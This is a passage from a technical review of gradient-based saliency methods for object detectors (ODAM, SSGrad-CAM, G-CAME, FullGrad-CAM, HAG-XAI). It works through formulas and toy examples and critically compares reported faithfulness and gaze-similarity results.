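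ODAM-Train lowered leakage on CrowdHuman from 56.9% to 51.3% and barely changed detection. FCOS's average precision fell from 87.8 to 87.5 with ordinary non-maximum suppression. People in the study were slightly more confident in their correct answers with the new maps, but accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.7%, a difference of one photograph in 150.

Faithfulness scores worsened on COCO, with deletion rising from 72.68 to 74.45 and insertion falling from 50.33 to 46.66. Zhao and Chan write that the results are still better than earlier work on insertion and on mask overlap, which they call visual explanation accuracy. The second claim conflicts with their table, where ODAM-Train scores 0.143 on mask overlap and D-RISE scores 0.157. The same two numbers appear in their conference slides. ODAM-Train's deletion score is also worse than D-RISE's.

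Mask overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness. It is the IoU between the object's mask and the map thresholded at a range of values, so Draelos and Carin's objection to IoU also applies to it.

Zhao and Chan concede a trade-off between faithfulness and separating objects, because a map that clearly separates them leaves out context. This explains why a separated map can be incomplete, but perhaps not why the scores fell after training. If the detector had stopped using context, a map without context would be as faithful to it as the old map was to the old detector. One would expect lower scores if the detector still used some of the evidence that its maps no longer showed. However, the deletion and insertion values come from two different detectors, so part of the change may have other causes.

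The separated maps help remove duplicate boxes. Ordinary non-maximum suppression can discard a real person who stands partly behind another, because their boxes overlap heavily. ODAM-NMS keeps such a box if its map differs enough from the others, and discards a less overlapping box if its map is nearly the same. Combined with ODAM-Train, it raised the share of heavily overlapping people that FCOS found from 61.6% to 75.1%, while the total time increased from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds per image. With the same settings but without ODAM-Train, average precision did not improve and the miss rate rose from 45.5 to 54.0, so the method depends on well-separated maps.

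### Who made the first instance-level map

Zhao and Chan call ODAM the first successful use of a white-box method to explain individual detections. White-box methods use a network's internal values and gradients. They exclude the earlier work of Saha and colleagues as category-specific, but that description does not fit DetGrad-CAM.

The claim to be first is wrong for the formula. In 2019, Saha and colleagues defined the target of DetGrad-CAM as the confidence of an object detected at a particular bounding box, so its result is a white-box map for a single detection. Limberg and colleagues had also applied the element-wise product to YOLOv4 in 2022.

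ODAM adds smoothing and maps for box edges, applies the method to several kinds of detector and, most importantly, measures the results. Saha and colleagues had offered a formula and a figure, which did not show how well element-wise maps work on detectors in general.

The extended journal version, *Gradient-Based Instance-Specific Visual Explanations for Object Specification and Object Discrimination* (Zhao, Hsiao and Chan, 2024), separates the question of which regions mattered for a prediction from that of which object the detector found. This distinction is useful because ODAM's largest gains, in leakage and in the user study with a right answer, concern the second question. Zhao and colleagues also compared the maps with human eye movements and studied whether people trust maps more when they match those movements. They also introduced ODAM-KD, which uses the maps in knowledge distillation,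 where one network learns from another.

### ODAM on detection transformers

Detection transformers contain attention weights, which describe how much information one part of the network takes from another. Zhao and Chan argue that these weights cannot replace a gradient-based map, because a detector may collect information from a region and then not use it. In DETR, the attention around a remote control covered more of the surroundings than ODAM's class map did. The attention for box predictions marked all of a zebra's extremities at once, while ODAM could show which parts mattered for the box's right edge.

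EIVE, by contrast, builds its maps from attention. Xiang and colleagues compared it with ODAM on five detection transformers, using correctly classified objects whose confidence and IoU both exceeded 0.5. The table gives the pointing scores on COCO as percentages.

| Detector | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM | EIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 13.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 84.8 |
| Conditional DETR | 18.7 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 88.7 |
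| DAB-DETR | 15.7 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 90.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 20.1 | 69.0 | 75.1 | 99.6 |
| DINO | 21.0 | 72.0 | 81.9 | 72.6 |

In a transformer detector, Grad-CAM's averaged gradients can differ between two objects of the same class, but this does not help enough. ODAM does far better than Grad-CAM on transformer detectors, though it is less reliable there than on FCOS. Its energy share was 26% to 35% on these detectors, compared with 73% on FCOS, while EIVE's was 76% to 92%.

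The choice of layer may explain much of this. Xiang and colleagues computed ODAM at the last stage of the backbone, the convolutional part of the network. The transformer's encoder then mixes information from different positions, so evidence for one box can come from many places on the feature map. EIVE uses the attention after this mixing. A compact EIVE map shows where the information in the box's query came from, but the features there may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

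The deletion and insertion results are less one-sided. For class confidence on COCO, EIVE had better insertion values than ODAM on all five detectors and better deletion values on three. These results weaken the case against attention maps, but they don't show that every region with high attention affected the prediction.

ODAM's advantage over D-RISE also depends on the images. On the low-light photographs of ExDark, D-RISE did better than ODAM in the pointing game and in all the deletion and insertion tests, for both DETR and Deformable DETR. With DETR, the highest point of D-RISE's map fell on the object 84.0% of the time, compared with 73.4% for ODAM's. ODAM still placed more of its map inside the box, 33% compared with 10% for D-RISE.

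ODAM took 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object on COCO, EIVE took 0.04 to 0.08, and D-RISE took 18 to 56. ODAM's time is about a hundred times the 2 milliseconds that Zhao and Chan report for FCOS, although both groups used the same model of graphics card. The gradient has a longer path in a transformer, from the prediction back through the decoder and encoder to the backbone, but the two groups may also have counted different steps.

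## SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++: keeping the average and adding a spatial map

DetGrad-CAM and ODAM can tell two boats apart because, unlike Grad-CAM, they don't average the gradients. In 2022, Toshinori Yamauchi and Masayoshi Ishikawa proposed Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM (SSGrad-CAM), which instead keeps the average as a measure of how much a channel matters and adds a map of where it matters.

### A weight for each channel and a map of where it counts

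The second map is called the space map. For a channel with gradient map g_k, it is the absolute gradient divided by its largest value in that channel, so it runs from 0 to 1:

$$S_k = \frac{|g_k|}{\max |g_k|}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \bar g_k \, A_k \odot S_k \right)$$

The bar again stands for the mean over all positions. Yamauchi, in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (2024), gives this formula along with an improved version.

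In the row of five cells, the first boat's box got eight of its ten points from the boat in cell 2 and the other two from the water in cell 1. The boat channel has a mean gradient of 0.4 and a space map of 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. The water channel has a mean gradient of 0.2 and a space map of 1 in cell 1 only. SSGrad-CAM gives

$$(0.2 \times 2,\ 0.4 \times 4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) = (0.4,\ 1.6,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

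This is the element-wise map (2, 8, 0, 0, 0) divided by five. In both maps, the boat has 80% of the brightness, the water has 20%, and the second boat is dark.

The two methods don't always agree this well. If a channel has no negative gradients, its part of the SSGrad-CAM map is

$$\bar g_k \, A_k \odot S_k = \frac{\bar g_k}{\max g_k} \, \big( g_k \odot A_k \big)$$

SSGrad-CAM therefore takes the element-wise map and multiplies each channel by the ratio of its mean gradient to its peak gradient. In the example, each channel has a single non-zero gradient, so the ratio is 1/5 for both and their shares stay the same. A channel whose gradient is spread over more positions has a higher ratio and gets a larger share.

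Suppose the detector also adds the water in the cell to the right of the boat, which brings the first boat's score to 12. The water gradient becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.4. The two maps are then

$$\text{element-wise: } (2,\ 8,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad \text{SSGrad-CAM: } (0.8,\ 1.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The boat supplied two thirds of the score but gets only half of SSGrad-CAM's brightness. The map highlights the right cells, but their brightness isn't proportional to their contributions, so HiResCAM's proof that the values add up to the score doesn't apply. SSGrad-CAM still has a weaker guarantee: a position with no connection to the score gets zero, provided the space map is not smoothed.

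For a classifier that ends in global average pooling, the space map is 1 everywhere, and SSGrad-CAM, Grad-CAM and the element-wise map are identical.

### Channels that cancel out

The space map cannot restore a channel whose gradients average to zero. For example, suppose a channel has two positions, with gradients [3, −3] and activations [2, 1]. The mean gradient is zero, so SSGrad-CAM gives [0, 0], even though the space map is 1 at both positions. The element-wise product is [6, −3], so the channel raises the score strongly at the first position and lowers it at the second, but SSGrad-CAM shows neither effect.

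Partial cancellation can be more misleading than complete cancellation. In the version of the five-cell detector that subtracts 1.5 times the boat activation in each neighbouring cell, the mean boat gradient is −0.2. SSGrad-CAM then gives −0.8 in cell 2 and 0.4 in cell 1. The ReLU removes the negative value, so the map shows only the water, although most of the score came from the boat.

This happens because the space map uses absolute values, so the sign at every position comes from the channel's average. With gradients of [3, −1] and the same activations, the average is 1 and SSGrad-CAM gives [2, 0.33]. The second position looks like weak support for the detection, although it counted against the detection.

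Taking the sign from the average has some merit, because one noisy negative gradient can't flip the sign of a whole channel. Whether this helps more than it hurts depends on how often real positive and negative evidence cancels in a trained detector, which can't be determined from the formulas.

### Grad-CAM++'s weights and the mask

Yamauchi identified another weakness of the average: it depends on the size of the feature. On a 7 × 7 grid, a channel with a gradient of 1 at a single position has a mean of about 0.02, while one with the same gradient at 12 positions has a mean of about 0.24. A small feature such as an eye can therefore almost disappear beside a large one such as fur, even if it matters as much at its own position. An element-wise map avoids this problem because it doesn't average the gradients.

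Grad-CAM++, which dates from 2018, addresses the problem for classifiers. It discards negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient before adding them up:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} c_{k,ij} \, \text{ReLU}(g_{k,ij})$$

The coefficients come from an assumption about the score, namely that it is a weighted sum of each channel's total activation. SSGrad-CAM++ changes this assumption for detectors by counting only the activations inside the detected region:

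$$Y = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A_{k,ij} M_{ij}$$

The mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. For Faster R-CNN, the region is the part of the feature map that goes into region pooling. Substituting the first formula into the second and differentiating twice gives

$$c_{k,ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}^2}\, M_{ij} + \dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}^3} \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A_{k,ab} M_{ab}}$$

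These coefficients are the same as those of Grad-CAM++ when the mask is 1 everywhere. SSGrad-CAM++ replaces the averages with the resulting weights w_k and leaves the space map unchanged.

The derivation does not fit well with the rest of the method. If the score were such a sum, every position inside the region would have the same gradient, so the space map would be flat there and add no information. The coefficients are better seen as a rule of thumb for weighting channels than as a result of how a detector works.

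The formula also breaks down for a linear score, whose second and third derivatives are zero. The original Grad-CAM++ avoids this by taking the exponential of the raw score as Y. Inside the region, the coefficient then simplifies to

$$c_{k,ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{k,ij} \sum_{a,b} A_{k,ab} M_{ab}}$$

where g is now the gradient of the raw score. Yamauchi does not specify the function, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If the first boat's region covers cells 1 and 2, the boat channel's coefficient is 1 / (2 + 2 × 4) = 0.1 and the water channel's is 1 / (2 + 1 × 3) = 0.2. Both channels end up with a weight of 0.2, apart from a common factor. The map is (0.4, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), so the boat's share drops from 80% to 67%. Without the mask, the second boat would also enter the sum for the boat channel and change the weights for the first boat's map.

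The new weights bring back the channel with gradients [3, −3]. The ReLU keeps only the 3, and with both positions in the region, its coefficient is 1 / (2 + 3 × 3), so the weight is 3/11, or about 0.27. SSGrad-CAM++ gives [0.55, 0.27]. The first position is visible again, but the second, which lowered the score, now appears as evidence for the object at half the peak value. With weights that are never negative and feature maps that have passed through a ReLU, no part of the map can show evidence against a detection.

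### Scores on COCO

Yamauchi compared six methods on COCO, using Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The deletion and insertion tests covered every detection with a class probability above 0.6. In these tests, Yamauchi first tracked the class probability alone, then a score that also accounts for the box, as in D-RISE. The pointing tests also required an IoU above 0.7 with the annotation.

| Method | Deletion, class (low is good) | Insertion, class | Deletion, class and box (low is good) | Insertion, class and box | Pointing game | Energy share |
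|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 | 0.241 | 0.655 | 0.389 | 0.127 |
| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 | 0.180 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.737 |
| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.781 | 0.201 | 0.766 | 0.624 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 | 0.142 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.150 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.916 | 0.135 | 0.867 | 0.911 | 0.726 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 | 0.102 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.743 |

SSGrad-CAM++ has the best score in every column. Its only loss was on the energy share measured with object outlines instead of boxes, where it scored 0.512 and ODAM scored 0.546.

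Comparing four of the six methods separates the effect of adding the spatial map from the effect of changing the weights. Adding the spatial map to Grad-CAM raises insertion from 0.650 to 0.916, while changing only the weights raises it to 0.853. Making both changes raises it to 0.942, so the gains overlap considerably. The spatial map accounts for nearly all the improvement in localization. It raises the energy share from 0.127 to 0.726, while the new weights alone raise it only to 0.150.

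Grad-CAM++ beats ODAM and D-RISE on all four deletion and insertion measures in this table, which is puzzling because it has one weight per channel and no spatial map, and 85% of its energy lies outside the box. It does equally well when the score includes the box, which suggests that the reason is not simply that the class probability stays high as long as any object of the class is visible. Insertion tends to favour spread-out maps, which could explain a high insertion value but not why Grad-CAM++ also does slightly better than ODAM on deletion.

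Yamauchi illustrates the difference between the two SSGrad-CAM methods with an image of a teddy bear. SSGrad-CAM marks a small area near the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also marks the eyes and ears. The detector could have relied mostly on the nose, so the wider map may not be more accurate, even though it looks more complete. The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence for SSGrad-CAM++ than this image.

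### Why two groups rank ODAM differently

The order was reversed in ODAM's own tests, where Zhao and Chan used FCOS on COCO and measured insertion values of 50.33 for ODAM, 43.35 for D-RISE and 36.18 for Grad-CAM++. Both groups used ResNet-50 backbones, so the backbone's design does not explain the reversal. The table lists the other choices that could explain it.

| | Zhao and Chan | Yamauchi |
|---|---|---|
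| Detector | FCOS | Faster R-CNN |
| Layer for the maps | Feature pyramid, just before the head | Not named for the tests |
| Smoothing | Gaussian, wider for larger objects | Same function for ODAM and the space maps, width not given |
| D-RISE masks | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Detections in deletion and insertion | IoU above 0.9 | Class probability above 0.6 |
| Replacement for deleted pixels | Random values | Not described |

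The detectors do differ, but that can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and Chan also tested Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, where ODAM did much better than Grad-CAM++, with an insertion value of 58.0 against 22.4 and a deletion value of 26.0 against 53.9. That test also used a different dataset and only the highest-scoring detection in each image, so the detector wasn't the only thing that changed.

The number of masks is an even weaker explanation. It affects only D-RISE, so it can't explain why Grad-CAM++ beat ODAM. Using fewer masks should also make D-RISE's maps noisier, which would favour ODAM in Yamauchi's comparison, but D-RISE still had better insertion values.

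The choice of layer may matter. Zhao and Chan show that maps from higher layers, such as the feature pyramid and region pooling, are smoother and more concentrated than maps from the backbone. Yamauchi discusses the backbone's last layer when defining the mask, but this does not show that the tests used it. Even if a difference in layers were confirmed, the size of its effect would be unknown, because Zhao and Chan did not measure deletion or insertion separately for each layer.

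Smoothing could also put ODAM at a disadvantage, because ODAM smooths gradients with their signs, while the SSGrad-CAM methods smooth a map of absolute values. In the five-cell example with negative neighbours, smoothing reduced the gradient in the boat's cell from 2 to 0.25. Smoothing the absolute gradient (1.5, 2, 1.5, 0, 0) in the same way reduces it only to 1.75. Smoothing can therefore erase evidence from an ODAM map but leave it in a space map. This might help explain why ODAM trails SSGrad-CAM, though nobody has shown that it happens often in Faster R-CNN.

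The two groups test on different detections, and the effect of this is unknown. ODAM's tests use only detections with an IoU above 0.9, where the detector located the object almost perfectly. Yamauchi's deletion and insertion tests also include badly placed boxes and false detections, provided the class probability is high enough. Scores for both kinds of detection would show whether ODAM does worse on the harder ones, but neither group reports them.

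The two groups found similar pointing results for ODAM, so they agree on how well it locates objects and disagree only on how strongly the regions it marks affect the score. ODAM's highest point fell inside the correct box 91.9% of the time in Zhao and Chan's COCO test and 91.6% in Yamauchi's, and its energy shares were 73.1% and 73.7% respectively. Grad-CAM++ scored 26.6% in the pointing game in Zhao and Chan's COCO test and 64.9% in Yamauchi's, which is close to the 62.2% that Zhao and Chan found with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

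*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) argues that existing methods typically consider each pixel's individual contribution and neglect what several pixels contribute together. It proposes a game-theoretic method to correct this. Deletion and insertion change many pixels at once, so a map that ignores combinations could score badly on both. But this limitation applies to both the SSGrad-CAM methods and ODAM, so it does not explain why the two groups rank them differently.

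These tests don't isolate the cause of the conflicting results on COCO. Each group's method also came first in its own tests, and the comparison of ODAM with SSGrad-CAM comes from Yamauchi, who helped develop SSGrad-CAM. Finding the cause would require testing the methods on the same detector, layer and detections, changing one choice at a time.

### G-CAME and a location fixed in advance

*G-CAME* also keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights, but it takes the spatial pattern from a Gaussian, a smooth bump that fades with distance. The method first uses the gradient to find the position on the feature map that produced the box. It then weights the channels by their mean gradients and multiplies each weighted feature map by a Gaussian with its peak at that position:

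$$G(x, y) = \exp\left( -\frac{x^2 + y^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

Here x and y are the distances from the box's position, and G runs from 0 to 1 after normalisation. The paper's main tests use YOLOX, a one-stage detector, and compute the maps at the last convolutional layer before the class output. A 1 × 1 filter follows this layer, so Grad-CAM would show the detector's class score at every position, as it does at the end of YOLOv2's head. G-CAME's map is essentially the same map with values that shrink with distance from the box.

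*G-CAME* sums the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, then subtracts the second sum from the first. Taken literally, the formula subtracts negative numbers, which would turn evidence against the object into evidence for it. If the formula is meant to use the absolute values of the negative weights, the result is the same as Grad-CAM's ordinary sum.

The width of the Gaussian depends on the size of the grid and the logarithm of the channel's mean gradient:

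$$\sigma = \log\left| \bar g_k \right| \, \log\sqrt{\frac{HW}{hw}} \; \cdot \frac{3}{\left\lfloor (\sqrt{hw} - 1)/2 \right\rfloor}$$

The image has H × W pixels and the feature map h × w positions. For a 640-pixel image, a 20 × 20 grid and a mean gradient of 0.01, the formula gives a width of about 5.3 positions, or 170 pixels, if the logarithms are natural. The result is negative, but G uses only its square. On an 80 × 80 grid, which is used to detect smaller objects, the same gradient gives about 6 pixels. The width grows as the mean gradient shrinks, so a channel that matters less gets a wider bump, which seems hard to justify. At 0.001, the width would be 8 positions on the 20 × 20 grid.

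For evidence from context, the shape of the bump is a more basic problem than its width. Apply a Gaussian with a width of one cell to the Grad-CAM map of the first boat, (0.4, 1.8, 0.4, 0.4, 1.8). The result is

$$(0.24,\ 1.8,\ 0.24,\ 0.05,\ 0.02)$$

The second boat has almost disappeared, as intended. The detector used the water in cell 1 and ignored the water in cell 3, but the two cells are equally bright because G-CAME dims nearby context according to its distance from the object, whether or not the detector used it. If the detector had relied on something three cells away, the map would show it at about 1% of its original strength.

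This also makes the pointing scores weaker evidence for G-CAME. A Gaussian around the box's position will usually put the highest point inside the box, even if the channel weights are meaningless. The 98% hit rate and the 67% energy share are therefore mostly evidence that the method placed the Gaussian correctly.

For very small objects, even the placement of G-CAME's map was unreliable. *G-CAME* defines an object as tiny if its box covers at most 0.5% of the image, which is about 45 × 45 pixels for YOLOX. On these objects, G-CAME's pointing score was only 0.158, compared with 0.127 for D-RISE, and its energy share was 0.261, compared with 0.009. In one photograph, D-RISE gave nearly identical maps for two traffic lights, while G-CAME separated them. This helps a user who wants to know which light the detector found, but showing whether the pole or the road helped the detector find it requires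 a map whose spatial pattern comes from the detector itself.

SSGrad-CAM meets that condition better because its spatial map comes from the gradient. But with Faster R-CNN, a spatial map from the layer that feeds region pooling can't mark anything outside the proposed region, such as a tap beside a sink.

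## FullGrad-CAM on driving scenes, compared with human gaze

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares saliency maps for YOLOv5s, a small one-stage detector, with maps of where people looked when searching photographs for vehicles. A longer version by the same researchers, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, adds Faster R-CNN and two image classifiers. Both papers propose an element-wise method called FullGrad-CAM, whose formula for a single object is the same as DetGrad-CAM's.

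### One map for the whole scene

Liu and colleagues trained both detectors from scratch on 69,400 driving images from the BDD-100K database, with labels for cars, trucks, buses, people and riders. Each detector found about 76% of the objects in 10,000 other images. The researchers drew two random sets of 160 images from these 10,000 and recorded the eye movements of 49 people on the first set and 27 on the second. Participants looked for cars, trucks and buses, pressed the space bar when they thought they had found them all, and then clicked on a blank screen where they remembered seeing them. For each image, the researchers pooled everyone's fixations and blurred them by about one degree of visual angle.

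A gaze map of this kind covers the whole scene, so the saliency map has to do the same. FullGrad-CAM makes an element-wise map for every detected object, scales each one to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up:

$$L = \sum_m \mu\left( \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial Y_m}{\partial A_k} \odot A_k \right) \right)$$

Here Y_m is the class probability of object m, and μ is min-max normalisation.

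When the maps are added together, the comparison no longer penalizes Grad-CAM for its worst fault, marking the wrong boat. In the row of five cells, the element-wise maps of the two boats are (2, 8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 8). After scaling, they add up to (0.25, 1, 0, 0.25, 1). Grad-CAM gives each boat the map (0.4, 1.8, 0.4, 0.4, 1.8), and the scaled maps add up to (0, 2, 0, 0, 2). Both sums mark both boats, so they don't reveal that each Grad-CAM map also marked the wrong one.

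Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe FullGrad-CAM as a way to make object-specific maps. That is true of the separate maps, but not of their sum.

### Dropping the negative gradients

FullGrad-CAM++ replaces negative gradients with zero before multiplying:

$$L = \sum_m \mu\left( \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial Y_m}{\partial A_k} \right) \odot A_k \right) \right)$$

FullGrad-CAM++ takes this step from Grad-CAM++ but leaves out that method's coefficients. The step changes the map where some channels raise the score and others lower it. If one channel adds 6 to the score at some position and another subtracts 4, FullGrad-CAM shows 2 and FullGrad-CAM++ shows 6. FullGrad-CAM++ therefore overstates the support for the object wherever there is also evidence against it.

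In YOLOv5s, the step can also remove positive contributions to the score. This detector's feature maps contain some negative values, and a negative activation times a negative gradient gives a positive product, which FullGrad-CAM++ discards.

### Scores on driving images and COCO

A higher deletion score is better in this study, unlike in most others, because the score measures how far the detector's confidence falls. At each of 100 steps, Liu and colleagues deleted or inserted an area equal to 1% of the total area of all detected boxes.

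The table covers the first 160 driving images. Its values are weighted averages of the scores that Liu and colleagues give for the 122 images with an occluded vehicle and the 38 without. Gaze similarity is the correlation between the saliency map and the gaze map, where 1 is a perfect match. The last row shows HAG-XAI, a method that the researchers fitted to gaze data.

| Method | Gaze similarity, YOLOv5s | Gaze similarity, Faster R-CNN | Insertion, YOLOv5s | Insertion, Faster R-CNN |
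|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| FullGrad-CAM++ | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| HAG-XAI | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.084 | 0.129 |

The element-wise maps resemble human gaze more than the averaged ones do, especially on Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues conclude that the element-wise maps can also be more faithful. The insertion scores support this for Faster R-CNN, but on YOLOv5s both averaged methods scored higher.

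The gap is much wider on COCO, where the researchers tested a released version of YOLOv5s on 5,000 images, once using all detected objects and once using a single random object per image.

| Method | Deletion, all objects (high is good) | Insertion, all objects | Deletion, one object (high is good) | Insertion, one object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.741 | 0.109 | 0.647 | 0.129 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.729 | 0.103 | 0.633 | 0.122 |
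| FullGrad-CAM | 0.521 | 0.004 | 0.407 | 0.005 |
| FullGrad-CAM++ | 0.521 | 0.004 | 0.407 | 0.005 |
| HAG-XAI | 0.756 | 0.133 | 0.679 | 0.160 |

FullGrad-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM even when there was only one object to explain, the case element-wise maps are meant for. The choice of layer probably explains most of this apparent contradiction with ODAM's results. Liu and colleagues made their YOLOv5s maps at the last convolutional layer before the detection head, and the head's 1 × 1 filters leave a gradient only in the box's own cell.

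A car with a 160 × 96 pixel box covers 15 cells of 32 × 32 pixels. If only one cell is bright, the map ranks about 7% of that area, or somewhat more after software enlarges and smooths it, and the rest is tied at zero. Most of the deletion and insertion steps then remove or add pixels in an arbitrary order. This would also explain why the two FullGrad-CAM methods have the same scores on COCO, because scaling makes their maps identical if both mark the same single cell.

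Liu and colleagues tried other layers. Earlier layers have larger areas of non-zero gradient but less informative activations. HAG-XAI's usual maps were more faithful than the other methods' maps from any layer.

### Gaze maps as explanations

The researchers also ran deletion and insertion with the gaze maps, removing or adding image areas starting with those people had looked at most. Although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked, their gaze maps had better insertion scores than all four gradient methods in most cases, and on YOLOv5s they had better deletion scores too.

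For image classifiers, the result was the reverse. On 144 ImageNet images, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps were more faithful to ResNet-50 and Xception than human gaze maps were. The researchers computed the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps just before global average pooling, where averaging the gradients loses no information.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors use similar features to find vehicles, and that current gradient methods fail to capture those features. The second claim is well supported for the maps they tested. The first is less certain, because a gaze map is a set of smooth blobs centred mostly on vehicles. Adding whole vehicles to a black image should make a detector more confident even if it uses different parts of the vehicles than people look at. A plain blob in the middle of every detected box would have been a useful comparison.

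Liu and colleagues also found that FullGrad-CAM beat the gaze maps on YOLOv5s when they had deleted only a small share of the area. They take this as a sign that the method finds some key features but not all of them. This result is also what one would expect from a map with a single useful cell per object.

Across individual images, the faithfulness of the FullGrad-CAM methods' maps was only weakly related to their similarity to human gaze. The correlation between gaze similarity and insertion was 0.18 on YOLOv5s and 0.09 on Faster R-CNN. Both are statistically significant, but the larger accounts for only about 3% of the variation. For deletion, the correlations were slightly negative and not significant.

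*Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data* gives some support to the idea of shared features. It compared layers of YOLOv5s with human attention and found that the neck, which sits between the backbone and the detection head, was more similar to human attention during object detection.

### The grid left by region pooling

The maps for Faster R-CNN have a different problem, a grid-like pattern that covers them. Liu and colleagues made these maps at the last layer of the backbone to show the whole scene, not just the inside of each box, and the gradient reaches this layer through 7 × 7 region pooling.

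With max pooling, as in Fast R-CNN, only one position per block gets a gradient in each channel. The blocks are evenly spaced, so the bright spots tend to be too. The dark gaps between them come from the pooling and do not mean that those parts of the car were irrelevant.

The grid also makes deletion hard to interpret. Filling scattered spots with random colours damages the texture of the whole car while leaving most of its pixels in place, so the score may fall sharply even if those spots had no special importance. On Faster R-CNN, both FullGrad-CAM methods appeared to score better than the gaze maps on deletion, but Liu and colleagues discount this result because of the fragmentation. Discounting it is reasonable, but leaves insertion as the only test of faithfulness on this detector, and insertion tends to give higher scores to spread-out maps, such as blurred gaze.

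### Fitting the map to gaze

HAG-XAI, short for human attention-guided explainable AI, keeps the element-wise product but learns how to process its ingredients. The formula is

$$L = G_2 * \sum_m \nu\left( \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \left( G_1 * \varphi_1\!\left( \frac{\partial Y_m}{\partial A_k} \right) \right) \odot \varphi_2(A_k) \right) \right)$$

G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian blurs, applied to the gradients and to the final map. Each function φ multiplies positive inputs by one learned number and negative inputs by another:

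$$\varphi(x) = a^{+} \max(x, 0) + a^{-} \min(x, 0)$$

When a⁺ is 1, the function is a ReLU if a⁻ is 0 and the absolute value if a⁻ is −1. The two functions have four learned numbers, and the width and height of each of the two blurs add four more, for a total of eight.

The last part, ν, divides each object's map by its total. If one car's map is spread evenly over 4 positions and another's over 16, the values become 1/4 and 1/16, so the smaller car is four times as bright. Liu and colleagues chose this because people tended to look more at small objects than at large ones.

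The researchers fitted the eight numbers separately for each detector, choosing values that made the maps for the first set of images as similar as possible to the gaze maps. On the second set, which they kept for testing, the correlation was above 0.7. HAG-XAI had the best insertion scores on both detectors and the best deletion score on YOLOv5s, where Liu and colleagues report that it was more faithful than even the gaze maps.

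Most of the improvement came from blurring. On YOLOv5s, the version without the learned parts appears to be FullGrad-CAM++, because the two have the same gaze similarity and insertion scores. Adding only the blurs raised gaze similarity from 0.355 to 0.668, insertion from 0.010 to 0.081 and deletion from 0.448 to 0.561. Adding the other two parts as well raised them only to 0.691, 0.084 and 0.566. On Faster R-CNN, the blurs alone gave a slightly better insertion score than the full method, 0.132 against 0.129. The full method lowered deletion on this detector from 0.776 to 0.670, perhaps because it smooths away the grid.

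A Gaussian chosen without eye tracking, like ODAM's, might therefore do almost as well. Without a comparison between the two, it is unclear how much of HAG-XAI's advantage comes from the gaze data.

The learned blurs make sense for each detector. On YOLOv5s, training widened the blur of the gradients, which spreads the single bright cell over more of the object. On Faster R-CNN, it barely blurred the gradients but blurred the final map, which hides the grid.

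The learned treatment of negative gradients is harder to justify. Training turned them positive on both detectors, and Liu and colleagues conclude that negative values also matter for an explanation. But a map that flips their sign shows evidence against an object as evidence for it. If the two boats are side by side in cells 2 and 3, in the version of the detector that subtracts 1.5 times the boat activation in neighbouring cells, the second boat lowers the first boat's score by 6. With absolute gradients and no blur, the first boat's map would be (2, 8, 6, 0, 0), which would show the second boat as strong support for the first.

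### Whether a human-like map can reveal a fault

HAG-XAI has only eight adjustable parameters, which are the same for every image, so it cannot simply replace the detector's gradients with a gaze map. If a detector relied on a distant traffic sign to find cars, the gradients at the sign would be large, and HAG-XAI's map would probably still highlight it.

Blurring hides a wrong cue more easily when the cue is close to the object. Suppose a faulty detector finds the first boat entirely from the water in cell 1, so its element-wise map is (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), while people look only at the boat in cell 2. The correlation between this map and the gaze map is −0.25. Blurring the map with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives (5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0) and raises the correlation to 0.25. Three equal weights give (3.3, 3.3, 0, 0, 0) and raise it to 0.61, but they make the boat as bright as the water, although the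 detector ignored the boat. Fitting the blur to gaze therefore favours the setting that hides the fault best.

Resemblance to human attention measures an explanation's plausibility, which is separate from its faithfulness. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* cites a definition of plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, whether or not it is faithful or the model is right. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that ordinary Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.66 to 0.89 with hand-marked features, but warns that such agreement cannot show how the network reached its prediction.

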